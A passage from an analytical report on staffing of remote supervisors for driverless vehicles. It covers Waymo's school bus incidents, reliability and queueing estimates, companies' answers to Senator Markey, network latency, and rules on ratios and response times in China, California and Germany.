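The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent its remote supervisors the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four human drivers had passed the bus by the time a supervisor in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and another human driver followed. There was no crash or injury.

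In this case, the car detected that it needed help, a supervisor was free and the connection worked. A company that measured only coverage would count the request as a success. The failure occurred because the supervisor gave a wrong answer and the car followed it.

All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. This assurance is most plausible when the vehicle can check the advice against its own sensors, for example by detecting a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. It is much less plausible when the vehicle asks a question because its software cannot interpret what the sensors detect. The Austin car asked whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

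The chance that a vehicle follows a wrong answer may therefore be much higher than the one in ten assumed above, at least for questions about what the vehicle is seeing. If vehicles followed every wrong answer, the example fleet would have about 35,000 such failures a year instead of 3,500. The 34 requests that found nobody free would then be less than a thousandth of all failures.

The safety board's preliminary report does not explain why the supervisor answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the supervisor held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because Waymo's supervisors without US licences work abroad and this one was in Michigan. The bus was standing still, so an image from half a second earlier would have shown the same scene.

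### Mistakes without a request

Other Waymo cars passed school buses without being told to. In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After stopping for a school bus, a car sometimes drove on because its software had classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

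These cars' software assigned high confidence to its wrong decisions, so more supervisors would not have helped. Such errors don't appear in coverage figures, which count only vehicles that request help. A company could improve its coverage by making its vehicles request help less often, which reduces the load on supervisors but may increase the number of mistakes that nobody reviews.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the whole system failed around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If that means 3,000 to 9,000 a week over about 20 school weeks, the cars failed in roughly one encounter in 2,000 to 6,000.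 The true failure rate could be higher, because other school districts may have had violations they didn't record. Even without counting those, the estimated reliability is between three and four nines, far from six.

Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. It cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, but we can't compare the two without knowing how often those drivers encountered a school bus.

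Incidents continued after the software update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the safety board added a 25 March 2026 incident to its investigation. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began a review of the recall on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The safety board's final report will probably not appear before 2027. CBS News expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24.

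### What a company can demonstrate

A company can test its coverage by counting requests. If each request has a chance *p* of finding nobody free, the chance of *x* requests in a row without a miss is:

(1 − *p*)ˣ ≈ e^(−*px*)

If each request has probability *p* of going uncovered, the chance of seeing no misses in *x* requests falls to 5% when *px* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a million goes uncovered, a company therefore needs about three million requests in a row without a miss. If it has one miss, it needs 4.7 million requests in total, and if it has five, 10.5 million.

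A company that only just keeps its promise is unlikely to pass the test. If its true rate is exactly one miss in a million requests, it has a 5% chance of handling three million requests without a miss. If its true rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A company that wants to prove 99.9999% reliability should therefore plan for a true reliability of about 99.99999%.

The test takes less time with a larger fleet. If each vehicle sends one request an hour for 16 hours a day, 60 vehicles would take eight and a half years to send three million requests, 600 would take ten months, 6,000 a month and 60,000 three days. A small company therefore can't demonstrate six nines in any useful time, however well it staffs its centre.

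Fleet size doesn't affect how long it takes to verify a limit on the whole fleet's yearly number of uncovered requests. A larger fleet sends more requests, but it must also leave a smaller share of them uncovered to stay within the limit. Showing that fewer than 35 requests a year go uncovered takes about a month without a miss, and showing that fewer than one a year goes uncovered takes three years.

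The result applies only if conditions stay the same. A month without a power cut is no evidence of how the team would cope with one. By the same calculation, a company would need 30 years without a mass failure to show that such failures happen less often than once every ten years. For these events, simulated emergencies and a plan for reducing the number of vehicles on the road are more useful than a record without failures.

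Software changes too quickly for a long record to stay relevant. Waymo's August 2025 release reached most of its cars in mid-September, and the company began replacing it on 5 November. The features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles were older, but they caused trouble around school buses only after the release, so no one could have predicted the trouble from a perfect record in July. A cautious company would restart its count after any release that could change when its vehicles ask for help or what they do with the answer.

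Wrong answers are harder to count than missed requests. Software can log whether a supervisor was free, but somebody has to check whether the answer was right. In the Austin case, cameras on the school bus recorded the car's mistake. To show that vehicles act on wrong answers in fewer than one request in 10,000, a company would have to review 30,000 randomly chosen requests and find no such case. At a minute per review, that takes 500 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person. A company can measure supervisor errors well enough to learn from them, but would struggle to show that they are as rare as six-nines coverage implies.

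A headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) refers to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. Suppose a company has shown six-nines coverage with 4,000 vehicles and 108 supervisors, or about 37 vehicles each, under the assumptions of the running example. If it keeps the same ratio as it grows to 20,000 vehicles, it will have 540 supervisors, and its coverage should improve because requests are pooled across a larger team.

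According to the Erlang B formula, the company could run the larger fleet with only 418 supervisors, or 48 vehicles each. That smaller team would provide the calculated coverage only if requests are independent, and the company's record with 4,000 vehicles is not direct evidence that it would. The company could start with 540 supervisors, measure how strongly requests cluster in the larger fleet, and reduce the number only as far as the new data support.

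## What ratios do robotaxi and truck operators run?

Seven companies answered Senator Markey in early 2026. Only Waymo told him how many supervisors it has on duty, and none told him how often their supervisors step in.

### Waymo in February 2026

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that it had about 70 remote supervisors on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. The often-quoted figure of 43 vehicles per supervisor comes from dividing the fleet size by the number of supervisors on duty. Waymo's letter to Markey of the same date includes both numbers, but the company withheld its ratio as confidential. Neither document gives the number of vehicles on the road at once.

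Four million miles a week averages about 23,800 miles an hour over day and night. That takes about 1,200 moving cars at an average of 20 mph, or 1,600 at 15 mph. Each supervisor would then serve an estimated average of 17 to 23 moving cars, about half the headline figure of 43. The ratio is probably higher in the evening, but it would reach 43 only if the whole fleet were out.

Seventy people can do at most 4,200 minutes of work an hour. That allows each vehicle at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour if all 3,000 are on the road, or 2.6 to 3.5 minutes if 1,200 to 1,600 are moving. Dividing the work by miles avoids guessing the speed, and gives at most 10.6 seconds of help per mile, or 106 seconds per ride.

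The practical limit is lower. By the Erlang C formula, 70 people can handle about 52 erlangs (an average of 52 requests in progress at once) if roughly 1% of requests may wait. That allows about 8 seconds of help per mile. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each took ten seconds, the team could answer a request from every car every 1.25 miles. The cars probably need help much less often, but the published figures don't show how much less.

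A post on Human Progress argued that 70 people could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the software handled the vast majority of situations alone. The figures partly support this. Seventy people could be helping at most 70 of the 1,200 to 1,600 moving cars at once, so the cars drive without a supervisor's attention at least 94% of the time. That rules out the idea that people secretly drive them. It does not show how often the cars need help, because a car that needs five seconds of help every two miles also drives alone almost all the time.

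About half of the 70 people work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American centres have the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police officers and towing, and collects data for regulators. The 70 includes this team, so a supervisor who spends an hour on a crash still counts towards the ratio. If the two halves worked as separate teams of 35, they could carry about 45 erlangs between them, compared with 52 for a single pool. The actual loss should be smaller, because either half can take routine requests.

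Waymo's figure of 70 remote agents is the number on duty at one time, although Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported that Waymo employs only 70. Waymo's example shifts run from 5 AM to 2 PM, 1 PM to 10 PM and 9 PM to 6 AM. Filling one seat for all three shifts every day takes 21 shifts a week, or just over four people working five shifts each. Seventy seats would take about 290 people, which is roughly ten vehicles per employee.

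### Growth since February

Waymo's fleet has grown by half since then. A recall in June covered about 3,900 vehicles (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). A Bloomberg breakdown by city adds up to at least 3,800 in September (cited in Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). That total is probably lower than June's because it adds up minimums such as "over 900" for Los Angeles. The November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A recall includes cars that are charging or under repair, so none of these figures is a count of vehicles in service.

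The supervisor count has been harder to follow. Jalopnik was still using the February number after the fleet had passed 3,800 vehicles. If Waymo still had 70 people on duty in November, it would have had 64 vehicles per supervisor across its whole fleet, and each vehicle could have received at most 56 seconds of help an hour with the whole fleet out. To keep waits as short as in February, Waymo would have had to cut the help each vehicle needs by a third in nine months.

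That is possible. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue. If each vehicle still needed the same amount of help, Waymo would need about 100 supervisors for the larger fleet. Keeping the February ratio would take 105, so pooling would save only about five people.

Ridership has probably grown faster than the fleet. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to estimate that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. In February, it was giving a little over 400,000 a week across all its cities. San Francisco and Los Angeles together had at least 2,100 cars in September. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo would have been giving about 650,000 rides a week in total, or 2.8 million a month. Herger's estimate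 of 4 million a month looks too high, because it starts from 1.4 million for the San Francisco area alone, which would leave very few of the California rides for the 900 cars in Los Angeles.

At 650,000 rides a week, 70 supervisors could spend at most 65 seconds per ride, compared with 106 in February. Hubbard also reports that nearly half of the miles in California carry no passenger. Supervisors have to cover these miles too, since an empty car can also get stuck behind a delivery van.

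Expansion into new cities would be expensive if each city had its own team. Herger lists only dozens of vehicles each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. If a city had 50 vehicles that each needed a minute of help an hour, a local team would need five people, or one for every ten vehicles, so that no more than 1% of requests had to wait. A shared team already serving 3,800 vehicles would need about one more person to serve those 50.

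The amount of help per mile can also rise. Infobae reports that 11 Waymo cars drove into closed motorway lanes after 1 October 2026, and that the company stopped using motorways nationwide in November after California banned it from them. Cars that stay on city streets cover fewer miles an hour and meet more junctions, so they may need more help per mile. If the eventual fix makes cars request help at more lines of cones, the number of requests will rise again even if the fleet does not grow.

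### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, which halted its driverless service in October 2023, told CNBC the next month that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that requests came every four to five miles. Press reports put its remote interventions 2.5 to 5 miles apart. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time.

If cars are assisted 2–4% of the time, one supervisor can serve at most 25 to 50 of them. At Cruise's ratio of 15 to 20 cars per supervisor, supervisors would have been busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%). Driving four to five miles takes 20 to 25 minutes at 12 mph, a plausible average for San Francisco, so the handling time would be roughly 24 to 60 seconds (2–4% of the driving time).

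Cruise also answered 98% of its sessions within three seconds, which narrows the range. If 300 cars were on the road, with 20 cars per supervisor and 4% assisted time, an average of 12 of the 15 supervisors would be busy. If each request took a minute, more than a quarter of requests would wait longer than three seconds. With 17 supervisors and 3% assisted time, only about 1% would wait at all. Cruise's response rate therefore suggests that its supervisors had considerable spare time and that the company ran well below capacity.

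Most of the gap between Waymo's 43 cars per supervisor and Cruise's 20 comes from counting Waymo cars that were not on the road. If only moving cars are counted, Waymo had 17 to 23 per supervisor and Cruise had 15 to 20, assuming that Cruise left out its parked cars. Cruise's cars needed 1.2 to 2.4 minutes of help per hour of driving. In February 2026, Waymo's 70 supervisors could have given each moving car about 2 to 2.6 minutes per hour while keeping waits rare. Waymo's cars may need far less help than Cruise's did, as the company's remarks about falling request rates suggest, but these numbers would look much the same if they did not.

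### The Chinese operators

Chinese ratios partly reflect regulation. According to Human Progress, China's regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. A company following that rule may have needed far fewer operators than it employed.

Chinese media reported in 2024 that Baidu's Apollo Go had about one supervisor for every three cars in Wuhan. For a fleet of 500 cars, that would mean about 170 supervisors on duty, more than twice Waymo's worldwide number. If Apollo Go still had that many in March 2026, when about a hundred of its cars stalled in Wuhan, each stalled car could have had its own supervisor. That would support the view that a shortage of supervisors did not cause the stall.

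Pony.ai told investors in August 2025 that it expected to reach 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of that year. The next table compares these figures and WeRide's with the American ones. The last column shows the most help each vehicle could receive if supervisors were always busy.

| Operator and date | Vehicles per supervisor | What the figure counts | Most help per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
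| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars | 3–4 minutes |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, 2024 | 3 | Press reports | 20 minutes |
| Pony.ai, end of 2025 | 30 | Company target | 2 minutes |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet | 1.4 minutes |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 17–23 | Moving cars, estimated from mileage | 2.6–3.5 minutes |
| WeRide, 2026 | 40 | Company average | 1.5 minutes |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia, 2026 | 3 | Local operation | 20 minutes |

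WeRide's software is unlikely to need 13 times as much help in Saudi Arabia as it does on average. A small fleet in a new country needs a minimum team however good its software is, and a company that has just arrived may choose to watch its cars closely. The figures of 30 to 43 in the other rows may also measure different things, so they don't show which company has the better software.

### Companies that gave no ratio

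The other six companies told Markey enough to show why their ratios would be hard to compare even if they published them.

Aurora's trucks run day and night, so on the 12-hour shifts that Interiano describes, each supervisor seat takes four people. If Aurora kept at least one supervisor on duty at each of its two centres, in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, it would need eight employees whether it had five trucks or fifty. An operator with 20 trucks on the road and two supervisors on duty would have ten trucks per supervisor, even if the trucks rarely called for help. A young trucking company's ratio therefore depends mostly on its fleet size. May Mobility avoids some of this staffing cost by covering only part of the day, with listed shifts running from 7:45 AM to 6 PM.

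Tesla's supervisors talk to riders who ask for help, lock and unlock doors, restart systems, change destinations and move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. A ratio for Tesla would therefore include some customer service that other companies may give to separate staff. Tesla's supervisors can also drive a car remotely as a last resort, which the company says avoids waiting for a first responder or field worker. Remote driving probably lengthens Tesla's average handling time but reduces the number of people it needs on the street. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained supervisor prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

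Motional gave the most useful evidence of how requests change. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. Its cars have since become better at changing lanes and driving around obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. If other requests per mile and handling times had stayed the same, total requests per mile would have fallen by 89%, and the ceiling on vehicles per supervisor would have risen about ninefold. The fall could have been smaller, since other kinds of request may have become more common as the cars went to new places. Motional's ratio would not be comparable with Waymo's, because its cars typically still have a person on board, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

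Zoox monitors how busy its supervisors are in real time. When they are stretched, it makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves sessions to another centre. A company that does this can run more vehicles per supervisor on ordinary days, because it does not need enough staff for every peak. Passengers wait longer when fewer cars are available. Zoox's ratio at a busy moment would look better than its demand would suggest, because it would have turned some of that demand away.

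Adding staff is slower. Motional trains its supervisors for about 60 days, and Waymo requires its staff to pass a test for each type of request. Waymo also removes people from live work as soon as they make a mistake and retrains them before they return. A company whose fleet grows by half in nine months therefore has to forecast its requests months ahead. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers, who already know the vehicles, as supervisors.

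### Network latency

Markey's office also asked the companies about delays in the connection between vehicles and supervisors. The table combines their letters with their later answers to his staff.

| Company | Where supervisors work | One-way network latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back |
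| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that each company sets its own safety threshold because no federal standard exists. It noted that no research has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous, but cited research that found 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving on the road, apart from Waymo's untried 2 mph tool, and it gave no latency figure. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters in a tight space. Tesla says its cars check connection quality before they accept a command, so a poor connection should prevent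 remote driving rather than make it dangerous, and somebody would then have to go to the car.

Markey's office treated Waymo's slower connection to the Philippines as a safety risk. Waymo argued that a signal's route through the network matters more than distance, and pointed out that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The longer delay to the Philippine centres has almost no effect on staffing. An extra 100 milliseconds each way adds a fifth of a second to an exchange, which is 1% more work if a request takes 20 seconds to handle.

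The office's objection to driving licences is about the quality of supervisors' answers. Supervisors in the Philippines must hold a local licence and learn American road rules in training, but they do not have to pass an American driving test. Only Waymo, of the seven, has a large group of such supervisors. Neither side published error rates by centre, which would show whether the difference matters.

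### Work outside the ratio

Supervisors are a small part of the staff that keeps a robotaxi service running. Waymo's letter to Markey also lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and test drivers. According to Jalopnik, each Waymo depot has about 70 workers who park, charge and clean the cars and fix technical problems. The worker Jalopnik describes was employed by the contractor Transdev, so a count of Waymo's own employees would leave him out. If each of the 14 areas in Herger's list had one depot of that size, the depots would employ about 980 people, or one for every four vehicles and more than three times the estimated number of remote supervisors.

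Drivers used to do some of the missing work. Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that robotaxi companies pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. It also describes a rider in Los Angeles who fell asleep on a six-minute trip. A Waymo supervisor tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

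Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, not counting riders whom supervisors woke without help. Even if each call had occupied a supervisor for an hour, the calls would have kept an average of only 0.015 supervisors busy, too few to affect staffing. They take much more of the city's time. If a supervisor cannot tell whether a rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, although only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

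Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Los Angeles Times that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. He said cities were subsidising the industry. A company could raise its ratio of vehicles to supervisors by telling supervisors to call 911 sooner, which would free supervisors but occupy ambulance crews.

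Cruise's figures show how much total staffing can exceed the number of remote supervisors. In the same month that Cruise reported one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, The New York Times reported that it had 1.5 operations workers per car. A fleet of 300 cars would then have about 450 operations workers. It would need about 17 remote assistants on duty at a time, which would take about 70 people to cover around the clock. Roughly five out of six operations workers would therefore have been doing other work.

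## Do laws set a ratio or a response time?

Of the rules compared here, only a Chinese trial guideline sets a ratio. California requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and from 2028 it will also require enough staff to respond to every request immediately. Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan make someone responsible for a driverless vehicle but do not limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. The United States has no federal rule on remote assistance.

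| Place | Rule | Kind of rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | One remote safety officer for at most three driverless taxis | Fixed ratio | Trial guideline since 2023 |
| California | Answer emergency officials within 30 seconds | Response deadline | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California | Enough staff to respond immediately to all requests | Staffing duty | Applies from 1 July 2028 |
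| Germany | A person must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving | Duty without a number | In force since 2021 |
| United Kingdom | A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems | Duty without a number | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules to follow |
| Japan | A supervisor must be on board or at a remote monitoring device | Duty without a number | In force since 2023 |
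| United States, federal | None | None | Bills in Congress |

### A fixed ratio

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set a ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles of "no less than 1:3". The ratio applies only to fully autonomous taxis, which may operate without anyone on board in designated areas if the city government approves. Buses must carry a safety officer, and trucks must in principle carry one too.

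Read literally, the ratio applies to almost no existing vehicles, because the guideline also requires a safety officer on board every "highly" autonomous taxi. That class corresponds to level 4, in which a vehicle does all the driving within set limits, and it includes commercial robotaxis. Chinese companies nevertheless run robotaxis with no safety officer on board, because cities also license them under separate rules for road tests and trial services. Shenzhen's draft rules, 深圳市交通运输局's *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, cover trials that carry passengers.

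The ratio has therefore probably served as a benchmark for cities, and practice has moved past it. The guideline allows local authorities to set stricter requirements but does not mention looser ones. Yet Pony.ai was aiming for 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of 2025, and Human Progress reports that regulators have relaxed the rule. Shenzhen has also revised its autonomous vehicle law, effective 1 July 2026. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that the revision opens the whole city to autonomous vehicles.

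California came close to setting a ratio by law. According to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a March draft of the bill required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times. State senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, argued that remote staff were responsible for "dozens of vehicles at a time" and that firefighters had no time to wait for them. By June, the draft allowed five vehicles per person.

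The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) then recommended removing the ratio. The committee's staff argued that the research behind the ratio also suggested one person could safely supervise more than five vehicles, that the vehicles would improve, and that the state should first see how companies handled the 30-second rule. An industry association had also asked the legislature to wait. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to the bill's "arbitrary prescriptions" in general. The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 contains no ratio.

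The research was the Coventry experiment, in which people watched vehicles continuously. Waymo's supervisors answer requests instead of watching, so the experiment was weak evidence for either draft. The Senate committee's staff had listed better grounds for choosing a number, including how often vehicles request help, how complex the requests are and how much they surge, but a ratio written into a statute does not account for any of these.

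The next table compares the two proposed ratios with the staff that the waiting model requires if each vehicle needs one minute of help an hour.

| Vehicles in service | Supervisors at 1:3 | Supervisors at 1:5 | Needed if 1% of requests may wait | Needed if one in a million may wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| 600 | 200 | 120 | 19 | 29 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 125 | 152 |
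| 60,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 1,077 | 1,155 |

A company with three vehicles and one supervisor complies with a rule requiring one supervisor for every three vehicles, although about 3% of its requests for help have to wait. A company with 6,000 vehicles and 125 supervisors has 16 times as many vehicles per supervisor as the rule allows, but only 1% of its requests wait. The rule also sets the same limit for good and bad software. If each vehicle needed 15 minutes of help an hour, a company with 60 vehicles and 20 supervisors would still comply, but up to 16% of its requests would wait.

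The main practical argument for a ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting the supervisors at their desks and the vehicles on the road, without the request rates and handling times that companies refused to give Senator Markey. But the rule must define how to count them. In the earlier example, the same operation could report anything from 15 to 60 vehicles per supervisor, depending on how it counted, and the legislative summaries of SB 1246 did not specify whether parked cars counted.

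A strict ratio also protects against a company's forecasting errors, because the staff are already there. With one supervisor for every three vehicles, 32% of the fleet could call at the same moment without waiting, and with one for every five, 18% could. The team of 125 for 6,000 vehicles could take calls from only 0.4% of its fleet at once. In the blackout example with 800 cars, a one-to-five rule would provide 160 supervisors instead of 40, and the number of stopped cars would fall from 400 to just over 70.

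A required ratio of supervisors to vehicles may encourage caution, because a company that must employ the supervisors anyway saves no staff by discouraging requests for help. Any rule that lets a company cut staff by reducing requests gives it a reason to let its vehicles decide more on their own, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

This protection requires many supervisors. If all of the 2,100 or more cars that Waymo had in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September counted, a one-to-five rule would have required at least 420 supervisors on duty, six times as many as the company had reported worldwide in February. In the running example, supervisors with three vehicles each would be busy only 5% of the time, and people in Coventry who watched three vehicles tended to intervene needlessly. A ratio also would not help when vehicles cannot act on advice, as may have happened in Wuhan.

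### A response deadline

Since 1 July 2026, companies that run driverless vehicles in California have had to keep a telephone line for police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to ensure that "calls are picked up within 30 seconds". The person who answers must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials beside a vehicle must also be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds through a voice device in it. Heavy trucks need the telephone line but not the device. The legislature passed these rules in 2024, more than a year before the San Francisco power cut.

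The deadline covers calls from people about a vehicle, but not the vehicle's own requests for help. A car could therefore wait ten minutes at a dark traffic signal without breaking the deadline, unless an official calls about it.

The California DMV also asks companies about the vehicle's own requests for help, but sets no time limit. Its *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules that took effect in April 2026, requires a company applying to test or deploy driverless vehicles to describe what triggers remote assistance, its response times, the average and maximum latency, and how it tested that its operations can cope with that latency. Applications must therefore include the worst-case figure that Markey sought from seven companies, at least for network delay.

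The department will learn less about vehicles that wait a long time and then drive on. Companies must report "vehicle immobilizations", but the definition covers only vehicles that someone has to retrieve or drive, on site or remotely. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of their 1,593 long stops, so at most about 64 of those stops would have counted. The new rules also end the disengagement reports from which Goodall derived his request rate of one every 397 hours. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department said these reports gave no meaningful safety insights. Their replacement covers system failures but again leaves out requests for advice.

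A deadline for answering the vehicles' own requests would adjust staffing to each fleet, which a fixed ratio cannot do. Suppose a regulator required companies to answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. In the running example, a company with 60 vehicles would need four supervisors, or one for every 15 vehicles. A company with 6,000 would need 108, or one for every 56. If the larger company's software got worse and each request took twice as long, the deadline would require roughly twice as many supervisors, while a ratio would not require any more.

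Such a deadline is weak because regulators would probably check it over a long period. Suppose the 6,000 vehicles drive 16 hours a day and send about 8.7 million requests in a quarter. A 99% target allows 87,000 late answers, which is nearly a day's requests. The company could answer almost every request late on the day of a power cut and still meet the standard. A regulator could prevent this by judging each company on its worst hour.

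California's rule requires every call to be answered in time, which no team can guarantee when calls arrive at random. Suppose a company has four people answering calls and receives six calls an hour, each lasting five minutes. About one call in 800 would wait longer than 30 seconds. If an emergency brought 30 calls an hour, each lasting ten minutes, the same four people could not keep up, and after an hour a new caller would wait more than ten minutes. A company can therefore comply almost perfectly for months and still leave a dispatcher on hold in an emergency.

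So far, the state relies on companies to certify that they comply. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asked the department to collect data on how often companies meet the 30-second standard, and was disappointed that the rules did not require this. From July 2028, companies must send the state quarterly records of how they responded to requests from emergency officials, and the state must publish summaries for each company. The law does not explicitly require these records to include how long each call took to answer.

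Another part of the same law requires companies to "continuously monitor the status" of each vehicle, and the person who answers the phone must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". If this meant that a person had to watch the vehicles, the Coventry result of five vehicles per person would be relevant, and Waymo would need far more staff to comply. Companies presumably meet these requirements with software that tracks the fleet and shows the supervisor where each vehicle is and whether it is moving.

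California's most useful rule for a mass stall may be one that lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, though it doesn't concern supervisors. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Withdrawing vehicles left the fewest cars stopped in the blackout example, and this rule lets officials clear an area without waiting for the company to decide, as long as they act early.

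### A duty to have enough staff

From 1 July 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to ensure that remote staff can "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". This probably includes requests from vehicles, although the sentence appears in a paragraph about the emergency telephone line. The law excuses a company if a wider telecommunications failure outside its direct control disrupts the vehicle's connection.

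The number of supervisors required depends on how the state interprets "immediately" and "all". In the running example of 6,000 vehicles, the company needs 125 supervisors if 1% of requests may wait, 152 if only one in a million may, and 6,000 if none may ever wait, even if every vehicle calls at once. The March draft already combined a duty to respond immediately with its ratio. Without the ratio, that duty could require anything from one supervisor per 48 vehicles to one per vehicle.

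The law also requires a company to have enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its own planning. A company with 6,000 vehicles might plan for about 150 sessions if it assumes that the vehicles request help independently of each other. It would plan for about 700 if it assumes that a tenth of the fleet could request help at once. The regulator would learn more by asking which assumption the company made than by checking that it bought the capacity.

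Cities will not be able to fine a company for having too few supervisors, because the penalties they can seek do not cover the chapter of the law that contains the staffing duty. They can seek up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician promptly to a stranded vehicle, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The state can refuse to renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the staffing duty. Under the April 2026 rules, the state can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, which would reduce the workload of an overstretched team.

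The final law also doesn't require information that would help the state judge whether a team is large enough. Earlier drafts would have required companies to keep records of how they staffed remote assistance and to give two state agencies monthly figures on how often remote staff took control, which the agencies would have published. The quarterly records in the final text cover emergencies, obstructions, crashes and technicians' response times, but not supervisors on duty or ordinary requests.

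SB 1246 also requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. In its findings, the legislature calls for the same location rule for anyone who gives a vehicle "remote input", but the binding text applies it only to remote drivers, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can continue to help its Californian cars.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for a person called the Technical Supervision, who can switch off a vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must propose a manoeuvre and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. If the vehicle makes a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers *unverzüglich*, which in German civil law means without culpable delay. A 2022 ordinance adds detailed requirements, including technical qualifications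 for supervisors.

Neither the Act nor the ordinance limits the number of vehicles per supervisor. The Act requires the vehicle's keeper to ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks. After an accident, a court could ask whether a delay was a foreseeable result of understaffing. The staffing required grows with the fleet's needs, as queueing theory suggests it should, but a company learns how much is enough only when an authority or a court decides. Under separate rules, Germany has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, in a five-year trial. A limit on vehicles per driver matters much less under these rules, because a person can steer only one vehicle at a time.

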